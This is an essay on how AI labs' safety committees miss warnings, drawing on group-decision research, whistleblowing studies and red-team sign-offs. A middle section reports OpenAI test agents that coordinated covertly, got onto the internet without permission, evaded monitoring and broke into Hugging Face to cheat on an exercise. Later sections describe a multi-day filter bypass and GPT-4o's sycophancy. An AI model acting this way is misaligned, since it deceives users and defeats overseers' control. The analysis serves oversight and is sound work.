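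Reimer and colleagues (2010) confirmed in a meta-analysis of 20 publications that groups discuss more shared than unshared information, but they found a smaller bias than they had expected. The bias was particularly small when groups had few options or less than half an hour, and it was smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally good. Many hidden-profile experiments have these features, yet groups still usually fail the tasks. Neglect of unshared facts in discussion is therefore unlikely to fully explain these failures.

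### An experiment with board members

Students might do badly because they have little experience of making decisions together. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) tested 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who receive substantial salaries and professional training. Working in 47 randomly assigned groups of three, they had to choose a manager for a fictitious organisation from three candidates with ten characteristics each.

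Candidate B had seven good characteristics and three bad ones, while A and C each had four good and six bad. Each member's information sheets covered only six characteristics per candidate, showing three good and three bad for B, and four good and two bad for A and C each. In a pre-test, all eight board members who saw the complete profiles chose B.

Members had ten minutes to memorise their sheets, without taking notes, and to write down privately their preferred candidate. They then handed in the sheets and had up to 15 minutes to reach a unanimous decision. The instructor told them that one candidate was objectively the best, but did not tell them that their information differed.

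Five groups could not agree. Of the 42 that did, eight (19 per cent) chose B, a lower rate than random guessing among three candidates would give. In 35 of the 42, at least two members had preferred the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups (83 per cent) chose that candidate. Of the six that went against their initial majority, four chose the candidate the remaining member had preferred.

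In the other seven groups, each member had preferred a different candidate, so one of them always favoured B, but none of these groups chose B. Having one member with the right answer was evidently not enough, even when the other two disagreed with each other.

The board members were generally confident in their choice and satisfied with how they had reached it. Their confidence, their satisfaction and the time they spent were not significantly related to whether they chose correctly. Groups that began with a majority were more confident and satisfied, and groups that talked for longer were less so. Members of a safety committee can therefore learn little about whether they decided well from how long a meeting took or how they felt about it.

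Coffeng and colleagues also gave about half of the groups a discussion procedure. In 15 groups, each member drew a card assigning them a candidate, presented everything they remembered about that candidate, good and bad, and kept their own preferences to themselves. Eight other groups filled in a balance sheet, marking each candidate plus or minus on all ten characteristics. Three of the 21 deciding groups that used a procedure chose B, compared with five of the 21 that did not. A lab that relies on a checklist should find this disturbing, since members who used a procedure took longer and felt that they had weighed the pros and cons better, but their groups did not make better choices.

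The experiment is too small to show that such procedures are useless. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval from these counts runs from a loss of 33 percentage points to a gain of 14, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Whether a group used a procedure also depended on which of six regional meetings its members attended. The researchers had no permission to record the discussions, so they do not know whether members never mentioned the missing facts or mentioned them without persuading the group.

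Other research also gives reason for caution. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues in which each group member argued for one assigned candidate. The groups exchanged more unshared facts but did not make better decisions. In a 1998 hidden-profile experiment, making groups accountable to an outside audience, which looked promising as a remedy for groupthink, improved neither the exchange of facts nor the decisions.

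Nicholson and colleagues list measures that have improved both, such as having the group rank all the options instead of just picking one, telling members who knows about what, and including a member who really disagrees. In their own experiments, asking groups to imagine that their choice had turned out badly and to explain why also improved both.

### Why the facts may not change anyone's mind

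One explanation is that members state their preferences and then negotiate an agreement, with the facts playing a minor part. In a hidden profile they agree quickly, because most of them prefer the same inferior option. A 2010 experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, which Nicholson and colleagues describe, supports the idea that learning other people's opinions makes members use the facts less well. Of the participants given made-up information about their fellow members' preferences, 28 per cent solved the hidden profile, compared with 61 per cent of those not given it.

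A more surprising explanation is that individuals can miss the best option even without a group discussion. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, gave students three lists of facts about candidates for a professorship. Together the lists favoured Candidate A, but each list alone favoured B. Of the students who received all three lists at once, 78 per cent chose A. Others received one list, wrote down whom they preferred, and then received the other two, with as much time as they wanted. Only 25 per cent of these chose A. Both sets of students ended up with the same facts and discussed them with nobody, so the main difference was that the second set had formed an opinion before seeing all the lists.

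Any distortion by the students may have been unintentional. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people give little thought to a fact that fits their opinion before accepting it, but examine one that contradicts it and so find more weaknesses in it. In earlier experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, participants rated facts that supported their initial preference as higher in quality, which helped explain why they kept that preference.

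The experiment was small, with 16 students in the group that formed an opinion first. The researchers had also labelled the first list as the student's own information, and people tend to trust their own information more. But the gap between 25 and 78 per cent is large, and it allows a useful calculation. Suppose three people exchange every fact perfectly, and each then has a 25 per cent chance of seeing that A is best. If the majority decides, the group needs at least two such members, and the probability of that is

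3 × 0.25^2 × 0.75 + 0.25^3 = 0.16

If instead one member who sees the answer can always persuade the other two, the probability of success is 1 − 0.75^3, or 58 per cent, so 42 per cent of groups would fail even with a perfect exchange of facts. Real groups working from the same lists did worse than either figure, with one success in 15. The seven Dutch groups in which a lone supporter of the best candidate lost the argument suggest that assuming perfect persuasion is far too generous.

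Repetition also affects people's judgments, even when they are told to ignore it. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played participants a recording about four people who wanted to join a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, and B had three of each. One version of the recording repeated B's good points, so listeners heard seven good statements about B and three bad ones. It also repeated D's bad points. Listeners who heard no repetitions rated D about 14 points above B on a 100-point scale, while those who heard the repetitions rated B slightly higher. Participants who were explicitly told not to let repeated statements affect their ratings still put B five points ahead.

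A second experiment gave a weaker result. D stayed in front, but his lead over B shrank by more than half. In a safety committee, several people will repeat the facts that everyone knows, in the report, the presentation and the discussion. A chair who reminds members that they have heard something before may not cancel the effect.

Forgetting is another reason groups miss information. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, repeated the experiment on choosing a candidate with cash payments. Each member earned a dollar for every good point of the chosen candidate and lost 50 cents for every bad one. Two of the 18 four-person groups that had to rely on memory chose the best candidate, compared with all 12 groups whose members could bring their information sheets to the discussion.

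Under the sampling formula, a shared fact comes up in a group of four unless all four members forget it. The researchers used the formula to calculate that each member would have had to recall at least 58 per cent of the facts for the group to have a better than even chance of finding the best candidate. The members recalled 33 per cent. The same students took part in every round and always did the memory rounds first, so practice may have helped them in the later rounds, but it can hardly explain such a large improvement.

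In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues cut the number of facts so that members could remember most of them. The formula now predicted that 78 per cent of groups would succeed, but only 35 per cent did. The best explanation they found was that members misremembered about 13 per cent of the facts, for example by recalling a bad point as a good one. Groups corrected 88 per cent of these errors when the fact was shared, but when it was unshared, nobody else could know that it was wrong. The researchers estimate that groups would have succeeded 67 per cent of the time if they had corrected errors in unshared facts equally often. The habit of dwelling on shared facts may therefore be more useful than it seems, since members may be checking them.

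Lightle and colleagues conclude that the failures have more to do with memory and task structure than with any defect in group discussion. This is hard to reconcile with Faulmüller's result. Lightle's students also wrote down a preference before the discussion, yet every group gave up the inferior candidate when they had the sheets in front of them. Faulmüller's students had all the facts on paper too, and three-quarters of them still chose wrongly.

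The most likely reason for the difference is that Lightle's students only had to add. Each fact had a price, and a member who disliked the total could not argue with it. Faulmüller's students had to judge how much it matters that a professor is helpful, or allows no interruptions in lectures, and an existing opinion can influence that kind of judgement. The experiments also differed in other ways, including that one tested groups and the other individuals. But if this reading is right, having the documents in front of a committee protects it much less when members must judge how much each fact matters, which is most of what a safety committee does, than when they only have to add up figures.

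### How much of this applies to a safety committee

In most hidden-profile experiments, strangers memorise a few dozen facts of equal importance and try to find an answer the experimenter already knows. A safety committee works from written reports, its specialists may have worked together for years, and it has no known answer to check its decision against. Some of these differences make its task easier and others harder.

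Written reports probably help. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) let groups of strangers use their own written notes in a hidden-profile task. Of the 44 groups, 23 (52 per cent) found the right answer, compared with 18 or 19 per cent in the experiments with students and board members, but the study had no groups without notes for comparison. A report that everyone has read also turns unshared facts into shared ones, but only if somebody wrote them down, and specialists often don't write down their sense that a test result looks odd.

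The equal weights are less realistic. In a release decision one fact, such as a reliable way around a safeguard, can outweigh everything else, so a single mention might be enough if the others understand why it matters. Faulmüller and colleagues cite evidence that people consider a fact more accurate and more relevant when another member of the group confirms it. If only the committee's biologist can judge a laboratory result, nobody else can confirm it. But her colleagues know that she is the biologist, and groups have solved more hidden profiles when members knew who was informed about what.

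Groups may benefit when their members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everybody had the same evidence. When each member held clues that the others lacked, groups in which all or most members knew each other did better, because they pooled their information. Coffeng and colleagues mention other research that links familiarity with less sharing. The evidence is therefore mixed, but it gives a lab no reason to fill its safety committee with strangers.

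Other differences make the problem worse for a safety committee. The board members knew that there was a best candidate and that they had to find that person. A safety committee doesn't know whether it is missing anything, and can stop looking as soon as its members agree. An employee may also withhold a fact deliberately, which participants in an experiment have little reason to do. And specialists are almost certain to form an opinion before they have seen all the evidence, because the person who ran a test has usually known its result for weeks before she reads anyone else's. She is in much the same position as Faulmüller's students who wrote down a preference after seeing one list, only a quarter of whom chose correctly.

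A committee can also postpone its decision, which the experiments did not allow. The board members had to choose within 15 minutes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, and a reviewer can question a colleague, but only if they suspect that the colleague knows something.

Nobody has measured how often real decisions are hidden profiles, in AI labs or elsewhere. Experimenters create hidden profiles on purpose, so a failure rate of 80 per cent applies only to decisions of that kind. At that rate, a committee would go wrong for this reason in 4 per cent of its release decisions if one in 20 were a hidden profile, and in 40 per cent if half were.

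There is some reason to think hidden profiles are not rare in safety work. The case for release tends to consist of headline results that everyone receives, while often only the person who ran a particular test knows the reasons to doubt it. But a report can just as easily give everyone an alarming result when only one engineer knows the reassuring explanation. The committee would then be too cautious, and would probably never learn that it had been.

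The easiest precaution is to have at least two members know each body of evidence firsthand. Lightle and colleagues recommend some such duplication because a second person can mention a fact that the first forgets and notice when the first gets it wrong. Nobody has tested this in a safety committee, and it takes time from specialists who have little to spare. A lab could begin with the evidence that only one person on the committee can read.

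## Getting warnings to the people who decide

Having two committee members who know the same evidence helps only if that evidence reaches the committee. Most warnings in a frontier lab start outside the committee, with an engineer reading a log or a responder answering an alert, and somebody has to pass them on. In the most detailed public example of this going wrong, OpenAI staff saw parts of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in almost eight weeks before the company understood what had happened.

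### What OpenAI's staff saw

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a difficult hacking exercise. The agents exchanged messages when they should have been working separately, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find out how to cheat on the exercise. In August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which also describes, more briefly, what OpenAI employees noticed and did.

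| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Not public |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call responders traced unusual network activity to the hacking exercise and the message board | Advised that the exercise did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and restarted the cyber tests |
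| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped the exercise, realised that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |

The restart on 7 July was probably the decision that mattered most. The agents got out again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when they dealt with the outage. Two sets of employees had already found the board, one in May and the other eight days before the outage response began. The responders closed the security hole they had found. If their leaders had known that agents had been helping one another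 get around the company's controls for weeks, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would find another hole.

The researchers running the exercise did not know either. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert them to what the agents were doing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI accepts part of the blame in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, which lists weak escalation of early warning signs among the causes. Where the technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, the summary says they "should" have. With that wording, OpenAI admits that a person or procedure failed.

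### What critics add, and what OpenAI has not disclosed

At least one warning reached senior executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent them months before the break-in. The employees were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, an OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them.

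These emails were a separate warning from the one that got lost, because they did not describe the message board. But they concerned the safeguard whose absence mattered most, the monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI was not running on the exercise.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, argues that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable. The argument is strongest for the days after 5 July, when responders had evidence of a serious compromise and the company restarted testing within two days. It is weaker for May, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other strange observations staff were dealing with then.

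The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research cannot settle this, because it examined how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excludes the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company may have limited the audit, while METR praised OpenAI for inviting its researchers back twice and sharing more data on request. Both can be true, because records of what the agents did don't show what employees were thinking, however freely OpenAI shared them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains no employee's reasoning.

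Several facts that would help to explain the failure are therefore still missing:

- whom the May team told, if anyone, and what that person did
- why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the exercise could continue
- who approved the restart on 7 July
- whether the Safety Advisory Group knew about any of this before 20 July
- whether the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard of the earlier escapes

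OpenAI writes that its established safety governance, in which it includes both bodies, has reviewed its repairs, but that review came after the break-in. Not For Private Gain wants the company to disclose how it informed the board's committee about each incident and what the committee did. More may come out through state attorneys general. Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

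### Which explanation fits

On the public evidence, the July restart resembles a company-wide hidden profile. The May team knew that agents could talk to each other and reach the internet. The June responders knew that agents in the hacking exercise were using the message board and moving through the network. The July responders knew about the administrator-level break-in, and the two employees who wrote to executives knew that monitoring was inadequate. Each of these facts can look like a fault that an engineer will fix, but together they suggest that the agents were helping each other repeatedly get around controls without adequate monitoring, which is a strong reason to wait before restarting.

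Participants in a hidden-profile experiment sit in one room and know they have a decision to make, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI's four sets of employees ever met, or that the May team knew anyone would be deciding about a restart in July. A better discussion procedure would not have helped, because there was no discussion in which the facts could have come up.

The explanation fits the June decision less well. Those responders already knew about the message board and the movement through the network, and still advised against stopping. If they had known what the May team had seen, they would have learned that the behaviour was a month old and had included forbidden internet access, which might have changed their minds. But they may simply have misjudged the facts they had.

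Nothing public shows pressure to agree, so there is no good evidence for groupthink. The executives' reply to the emails shows pressure to be quick instead. Two people objected openly, and executives heard them but put the schedule first. Groupthink among the responders remains possible because OpenAI has published so little about its employees' reasoning, but an investigator would need records of their conversations to establish it.

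### Why people keep a warning to themselves

There is no sign that the May team concealed anything. Its members may have reported what they saw to someone who did not pass it on, or they may have thought it was only a curiosity. Still, employees often do not volunteer bad news, so a lab that relies on them to do so can miss warnings.

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, mostly in professional jobs, and 85 per cent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small and not random, so the percentage can't be used as an estimate for AI labs. The reasons are more informative, because protecting employees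 from dismissal addresses neither of them.

Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) reports four studies, beginning with interviews at a large high-technology company. Many employees followed unspoken rules about when to keep quiet, even without a threatening boss. These included not raising a problem without solid data or a solution, and not going over their manager's head. In a case like the May sighting, an engineer who has seen an agent do something strange once and cannot explain it has neither data nor a solution, so she may wait until she understands it better.

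Managers seem to affect whether staff speak up. For *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers of a restaurant chain. Employees who considered their manager open to suggestions spoke up more, and the researchers traced much of this to employees feeling safe doing so. For *Making It Safe* (2006), Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff of 23 newborn intensive care units. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists, but these differences were smaller where leaders invited and appreciated contributions. Both studies rely on surveys, so they cannot rule out that managers become more open when their staff bring them good ideas.

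People also withhold facts because it benefits them. In *From Cooperative to Motivated Information Sharing in Groups* (2004), Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero objected that hidden-profile research treats members as cooperative people who merely forget or overlook things. They argued that real members have their own goals and choose what to mention, whom to tell and how to present it. Their article is a review and does not test this view.

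Later experiments also suggest that people withhold information from their group when they have competitive or selfish motives. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (2009), Toma and Butera gave groups of three a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool what each of them knows to find the best answer. They led some groups to see the task as a competition among members. Competing members held back more of the facts that only they knew, but not significantly more of the facts that everybody knew, and their groups made worse decisions. A second experiment traced the behaviour partly to mistrust. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Thing to Do When Sharing Information* (2010), Steinel, Utz and Koning reported that selfishly motivated participants concealed or even falsified information when it was both important and known only to them.

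Reporting rules may help less than some people expect. Toma and Butera found that competing groups made worse decisions mainly because members refused to give up their initial preferences, and that withheld facts explained little of the difference. If a product team and a safety team are competing over a launch date, requiring both to share everything they know may leave them as far apart as before.

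These experiments used students with little to lose. An employee of a frontier lab may hold shares whose value depends on the launch, which gives her a stronger motive to stay silent, but she may also have joined the company to prevent a disaster. Employees' past experience of raising concerns probably matters too. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), staff took concerns about the protection of company secrets to OpenAI's leaders and its board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Employees who believe management has other priorities have less reason to report the next problem, even if they are wrong.

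### Making reports harder to lose

In response to the incident, OpenAI is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under that last rule, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the June exercise continue, whereas they actually looked for a reason to stop it. They had confirmed that the activity was real, so they would have had to pause the exercise if the rule also covered alerts from a network security tool. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after studying this incident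 closely, and the next one may look different.

A simpler measure is to require a list of open anomalies before each deployment decision and each restart after an incident. The committee or the responsible managers would receive every unexplained observation, with the name of the person who made it. With such a list, the people who restarted the tests could have learned of the May sighting. An engineer could also add an entry without having data or a solution.

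No one has published a trial of such a list in an AI lab. The closest good evidence probably comes from surgery, where checklists make a team stop and voice its concerns. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group. When Ontario made checklists compulsory, Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals before and after the change in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. One plausible explanation is that a list helps when staff use it to talk to each other and does little when they fill it in only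 because they must.

The other difficulty is volume. Suppose staff see 500 anomalies a month, of which one is serious, and the person sorting them escalates 90 per cent of serious anomalies and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The committee would receive about 28 harmless reports for every serious one, and might soon stop reading carefully. Someone therefore needs to group related entries on the list, so that three reports of agents communicating, from three teams, arrive as one item with a history. Such grouping would have been especially useful to OpenAI's leaders in early July.

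Naming one owner for each body of evidence, such as the cyber tests or the monitoring records, would make somebody responsible for getting warnings to the committee. The committee could ask her what she has seen that she cannot explain. Support for this comes from hidden-profile experiments in which groups did better when members knew who was informed about what. However, everybody in those groups was in the same room, and an owner in a large company may not hear about a warning sign herself. She is also one more person who could leave something out, so it is worth having a second person read the raw evidence.

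Giving junior staff more direct access to the committee reduces the number of people who can drop a warning. If a warning has to pass through four people, and each passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the committee with probability 0.8^4, or 41 per cent. If it has to pass through only one such person, the probability is 80 per cent. Adding a second four-person route to the first raises the probability from 41 to 65 per cent, but only if the two routes fail independently. They will not fail independently if everybody in both finds the same observation harmless.

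The evidence from the newborn units suggests that leaders have to ask lower-status people for contributions as well as give them formal access. Access also doesn't guarantee a good response. The two OpenAI employees wrote directly to top executives, who had a launch schedule to meet. A route to the Safety Advisory Group might have served them better, provided that the group had to record its answer.

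### Confidential channels and the law

Some employees will not give a warning under their own name. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to anonymously report possible violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to report the officer's conduct to the board. The route to the board matters because the officer is one of the two people who make the company's main safety decisions.

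Some evidence suggests that companies benefit when employees use internal reporting channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed records from a large provider of reporting systems to American companies. Companies whose employees filed more internal reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and paid less in government fines, so a low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign. However, the study only compares companies, and those with more reports may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the result.

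Aviation's experience suggests that reports should go to a body that cannot punish the people who file them. The American aviation regulator started a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing reports, and the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The programme has since collected well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can calculate from the reports how many accidents the programme has prevented.

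Confidential reporting channels have two weaknesses for safety committees. Anonymity offers little protection when only three people could have read a particular log. Most channels are also designed for reporting wrongdoing. The May team had seen models misbehave, which need not violate any policy, so a form for reporting violations would probably not have prompted a report. A lab needs a protected channel for reporting misconduct and a separate one, with a low threshold, for reporting anything odd.

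The law has a similar gap. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes an open letter in which more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better whistleblower protection. They argued that ordinary protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this gap. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update anyone who files a report every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

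The quarterly minimum is slow for a problem like OpenAI's, which went from outage to break-in within a week. The protection covers employee reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but the act does not name outside evaluators such as METR.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that protection alone may not bring people forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Rewards may therefore work better than protection, but they are better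 suited to provable fraud against a government than to an uncertain test result.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026 shows how quickly trust in any channel for warnings can suffer. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the affair was making current employees "afraid to speak".

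Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The dismissals came after the break-in, so they do not explain why the earlier warnings failed to reach the right people. But employees decide whether to report the next anomaly based on what they believe happened to these three, and OpenAI has not publicly given its specific reasons for dismissing them. A lab can reduce the harm to reporting by writing down in advance what staff may share with an outside evaluator, and by having someone outside the reporting line review the dismissal of anyone who recently raised a safety concern.

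## Signing off red-team results

Warnings from testing often reach a safety committee only as a red-team sign-off. Committee members learn from it that people looked for ways the model could cause harm and that somebody is satisfied with the result.

She does not learn which version of the model the testers used, how long they had, or what access they were given. A lab may keep training a model, rewriting its instructions or adjusting its filters after testing begins, so the testers may have worked on a version that no customer will use. Testers who can switch off the safeguards find out more about a model's abilities than testers who have only the customer's chat window. Some findings may still be unresolved, and the engineer who wrote a fix may also be the person who judged it sufficient.

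A report that testers found nothing means little without the number of attempts. If testers try 300 times to get past a safeguard and fail every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 per cent. A team that tries only 30 times and always fails could report the same result, but it could only be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 10 per cent.

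### From the tester's log to the slide

In the earlier example, the finding that a model will help with a weapon if the user spreads the request over several days might pass through four documents.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Tester's log | Spreading the request over three days worked in 11 of 40 attempts. Since Tuesday's filter change, 2 of 40 still work. No time to try other languages. |
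| Red-team report | Requests spread over several days can get past the filter. A fix cut the success rate from 28 to 5 per cent. Tests in other languages are outstanding. |
| Summary for the committee | Multi-day bypass largely fixed. |
| Slide | Red-teaming complete, no blocking issues. |

Between the third line and the fourth, someone decided that the remaining problem should not block the release, and the slide omits that person's name. Nobody has lied, but a member who sees only the slide cannot ask about other languages, because she does not know that anyone meant to test them. The 5 per cent figure is also imprecise, since two successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 to about 17 per cent.

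A slide of this kind played a part in the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, while the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers briefed NASA managers on a piece of insulating foam that had hit its wing during launch. One slide's heading described the test data as indicating "conservatism", which sounds reassuring. Near the bottom, the engineers gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The piece that hit the wing was therefore 640 times larger than those tested. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. NASA's managers were used to foam strikes, so a clearer slide might not have changed their minds.

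### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had been invited to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that a week had been enough to complete them but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

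The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and that safety staff had no time to double-check their work. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasiveness. OpenAI's published safety report rated the model on the borderline of "medium" risk for persuasion, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. More time might therefore not have changed the decision, though nobody could have known that when the tests ended.

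Shorter tests are more likely to miss flaws. In a simple model, testers come across a particular flaw on average once in every three weeks of work and are equally likely to find it on any day. The probability of finding it within t weeks is then 1 − e^(−t/3), which is 28 per cent after one week, 63 per cent after three and 86 per cent after six. A sign-off that omitted the testing time would read the same in each case.

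Complaints about rushed testing have continued. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models. By the summer of 2026, however, the company was more willing to halt work. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, it did so after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also spent more than three weeks gathering further evidence before it classed Astra as Critical. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October because the model had failed its safety tests.

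David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after writing the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He praised his former colleagues' effort but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. One resignation cannot establish how rushed the tests were, but Robinson was well placed to know. OpenAI responded that it is tightening security in its testing systems and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage.

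### What deadlines do to a group

Research on groups only partly supports the idea that time pressure makes decisions worse. In *Group Decision Making* (1999), Kelly and Karau had groups of three choose which of two cholesterol drugs to market. Time pressure could improve or worsen the decision, depending on members' initial preferences. One reading is that a hurried group goes with what its members already think, which does no harm when those members are right.

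Adding an hour to the committee's meeting is not an obvious remedy, because the evidence on meeting length is mixed. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson and colleagues (1996) gave 24 hospital teams of three some facts about a patient that everyone knew and others that only one member knew. The shared facts tended to come up earlier, so a short meeting may end before a member raises the facts that matter most. However, Reimer and colleagues found that groups favour shared facts less strongly when time is short, and the Dutch board members who talked for longer chose no better.

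Hurry can make people less likely to respond to something unexpected. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Help was offered by 63 per cent of the students who had time to spare and 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. The study is old and small, and stopping for a stranger differs from investigating an odd test result, but a tester who is behind schedule faces a similar choice about whether to stop and investigate.

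Anaesthetists are closer to the position of someone who signs off red-team results, because they can refuse to let an operation start. Gaba, Howard and Jump surveyed anaesthetists in California for *Production Pressure in the Work Environment* (1994), and about half had seen a patient's safety compromised by pressure to keep to schedule. Around 30 per cent reported strong pressure from surgeons to go ahead with a case the anaesthetist wanted to cancel. Fewer than half of the recipients replied, and those who had experienced such pressure may have been more likely to do so.

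Together with the arithmetic of testing, this evidence suggests that a lab with a spare week should use it for more testing, although none of it measures how a launch date affects a red team.

### The update that felt slightly off

In the second GPT-4o case, the warning reached the decision-makers, who released the model anyway. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

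OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the review. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, staff ran automated evaluations and safety tests, experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

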